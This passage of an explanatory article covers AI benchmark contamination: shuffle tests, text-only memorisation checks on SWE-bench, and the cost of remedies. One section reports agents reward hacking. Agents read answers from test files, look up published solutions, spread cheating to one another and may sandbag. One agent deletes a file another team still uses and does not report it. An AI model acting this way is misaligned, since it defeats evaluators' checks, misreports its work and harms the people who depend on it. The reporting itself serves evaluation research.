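If the original beats all 99 shuffles, k is 0 and p = 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would give a result this strong only 1% of the time. The probability that the model is contaminated also depends on how common contamination is, as with betting alerts, so p = 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of contamination.

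A test with 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01, and each extra shuffle takes more computing time. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the benchmark into 50 pieces, shuffled the questions within each one, and tested whether the published order was consistently more probable than the average shuffle. This version can produce far smaller p-values with about the same amount of computing.

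To check the test's sensitivity, they trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten sets of test questions. The test detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times, with a p-value of about one in 50 billion for one of them. It missed all three sets inserted only once. In further experiments, detection became feasible at around four copies of a set.

The researchers also tested four public models on seven ordinary benchmarks. One of the 28 tests gave a low p-value, 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Even if none of the models had been trained on the benchmark questions, 28 tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time, so the researchers rightly treated the result as borderline.

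The main innocent explanation for a positive result is that the questions weren't published in random order. They might be numbered, or similar ones might sit next to each other. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists of 57 separate files, and 14 of them gave positive results for models that couldn't have trained on them. Benchmark makers could prevent this by shuffling their questions before publication.

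The test also usually misses models that trained on reworded or reordered questions, because it looks for the original wording and order. Mistral-7B's p-value on GSM8k was 0.507, which is no evidence of contamination, yet Zhang and colleagues found inflated GSM8k scores across most of the Mistral family. These findings can both be right if the models learned from similar problems or from copies in a different order.

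A further obstacle is that the test needs the model's probabilities. Many commercial models return only text.

### Newer methods that need only text

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) use the text a model writes and the public history of the software projects behind a benchmark. They first test whether the model was trained on a given project. They pick words in the project's code that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context, show the model the code leading up to each one, and count how often it produces the exact word.

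Suppose a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time. In 20 attempts it should get about two right, and the chance of seven or more is 0.24%. If the model being tested gets seven or more right, the researchers check whether the benchmark's fix was still in the project's code shortly before the model's training data ended. If it was, the model probably trained on the answer.

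The method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of clean problems on three models whose training data is public. Wu and colleagues then removed the flagged problems from SWE-bench Verified. The top ten entries' success rates on problems that would take a person one to four hours fell by more than 20% of their original value. But the remaining problems may be harder, because most are ones whose original fix the project later rewrote or removed.

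The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, as the formula above predicts, since better models gain less from memorized answers. This is compatible with OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. OpenAI was concerned with the last few points near the top, where many of the unsolved problems had hidden requirements that a model could hardly meet without having seen the answer.

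*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measures how much a model has memorized. The researchers give the model a problem's ID and reveal the description a piece at a time, without showing it the code. They record whether it can name the affected files, explain the fix or reproduce it. An exact copy of the fix is much stronger evidence of memorization than a correct file name, which the model may have guessed.

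A simpler check is to compare a model's successful solutions with the official ones. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer coding benchmark, reports little similarity between them but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorization. Wu and colleagues explain that a model may remember how a repair works and write it differently. It may also write similar code without having memorized it, because the description leaves little choice.

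Researchers also use AI models as checkers. In a pilot experiment for *Cross-Context Verification*, checkers that could see earlier checkers' conclusions tended to agree with them, which removed the benefit of a second opinion.

### When the model does the cheating

Training data can inflate a model's score, but models that work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps, can also cheat during the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the check without doing the task. Nobody pays the model to do this. A likely cause is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which can also reward shortcuts.

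Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models on 25 ordinary tasks that are kept private. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ between models from the same company.

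In one test, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A program that checked only free space would have marked this as a success.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) asks in a subheading whether this is the end of reward hacking. Other results from 2026 suggest that it isn't. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests. All five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it afterward, they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute regards its rates as minimums because the AI monitor may have missed some cheating.

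*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited every attempt by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models were not warned against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. The difference of about 15 points is the most that cheating could have added, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task anyway.

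Warnings reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. Four models cheated more under a warning than without one.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), a third of agents cheated in the first round, before they saw anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The basketball ring also grew as players brought in teammates, but those players expected a share of the money.

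A model might also cheat by deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging, which is the AI counterpart of point shaving. Evaluators couldn't tell from a low score alone whether it had done so.

### What the remedies cost

Benchmark makers can keep their questions secret, replace them regularly or let someone other than the developer run the test. These remedies solve different problems:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
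|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Training on the questions, as long as they stay secret | Cheating during the test, errors that outsiders can't spot | Writing and checking private questions |
| Refreshed questions | Gains from memorizing old questions | Training on the style of the questions | Writing and checking again for every edition |
| Outside re-running | Developers choosing favorable settings or results | Contamination | Computing time and people to read the records |

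Good questions are expensive to produce, whether they are secret or new. Scale AI discarded 43% of the arithmetic problems its writers produced for GSM1k. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had each of 1,699 problems reviewed three times. That made about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every problem it kept, and many flawed problems still got through. If a review takes half an hour and an engineer costs $100 an hour, both illustrative figures, reviewing one edition would cost about $255,000.

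Secret questions also become less secret with use, because testing a commercial model means sending its developer the questions, as Epoch had to do. Scale kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve in case the rest leaked that way, and promised to publish the full set by June 2025. A publication deadline is a good compromise because it eventually lets outsiders check the questions for errors.

A private test protects buyers only if the company selling the model doesn't control it. FrontierMath's held-out set was useful because OpenAI didn't have the solutions. But Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on its own coding test, which no outsider can check.

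A benchmark that regularly adds new questions needs less secrecy. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming problem was published, so evaluators can test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. But scores on this year's questions aren't directly comparable with scores on last year's unless someone retests the older models.

Independent testing doesn't solve the problem of memorized answers, but it makes the comparison fairer. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gives every model the same basic software instead of the developer's own. An outside evaluator can also read the records of what each model did. This is slow, as Kouremetis had to audit 1,518 attempts for just 23 tasks, but it is the only one of these remedies that would catch a model looking up the answers.

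For tests that people will keep using anyway, Ganhotra proposes an easier improvement, publishing an audit trail with every score. The trail would list known faults and checks for leaks, and include a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic already does something similar by screening the SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization and leaving the suspect problems out of its headline scores. OpenAI has not published its verdicts on the individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If it did, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could easily recalculate the model's score without the broken tasks.
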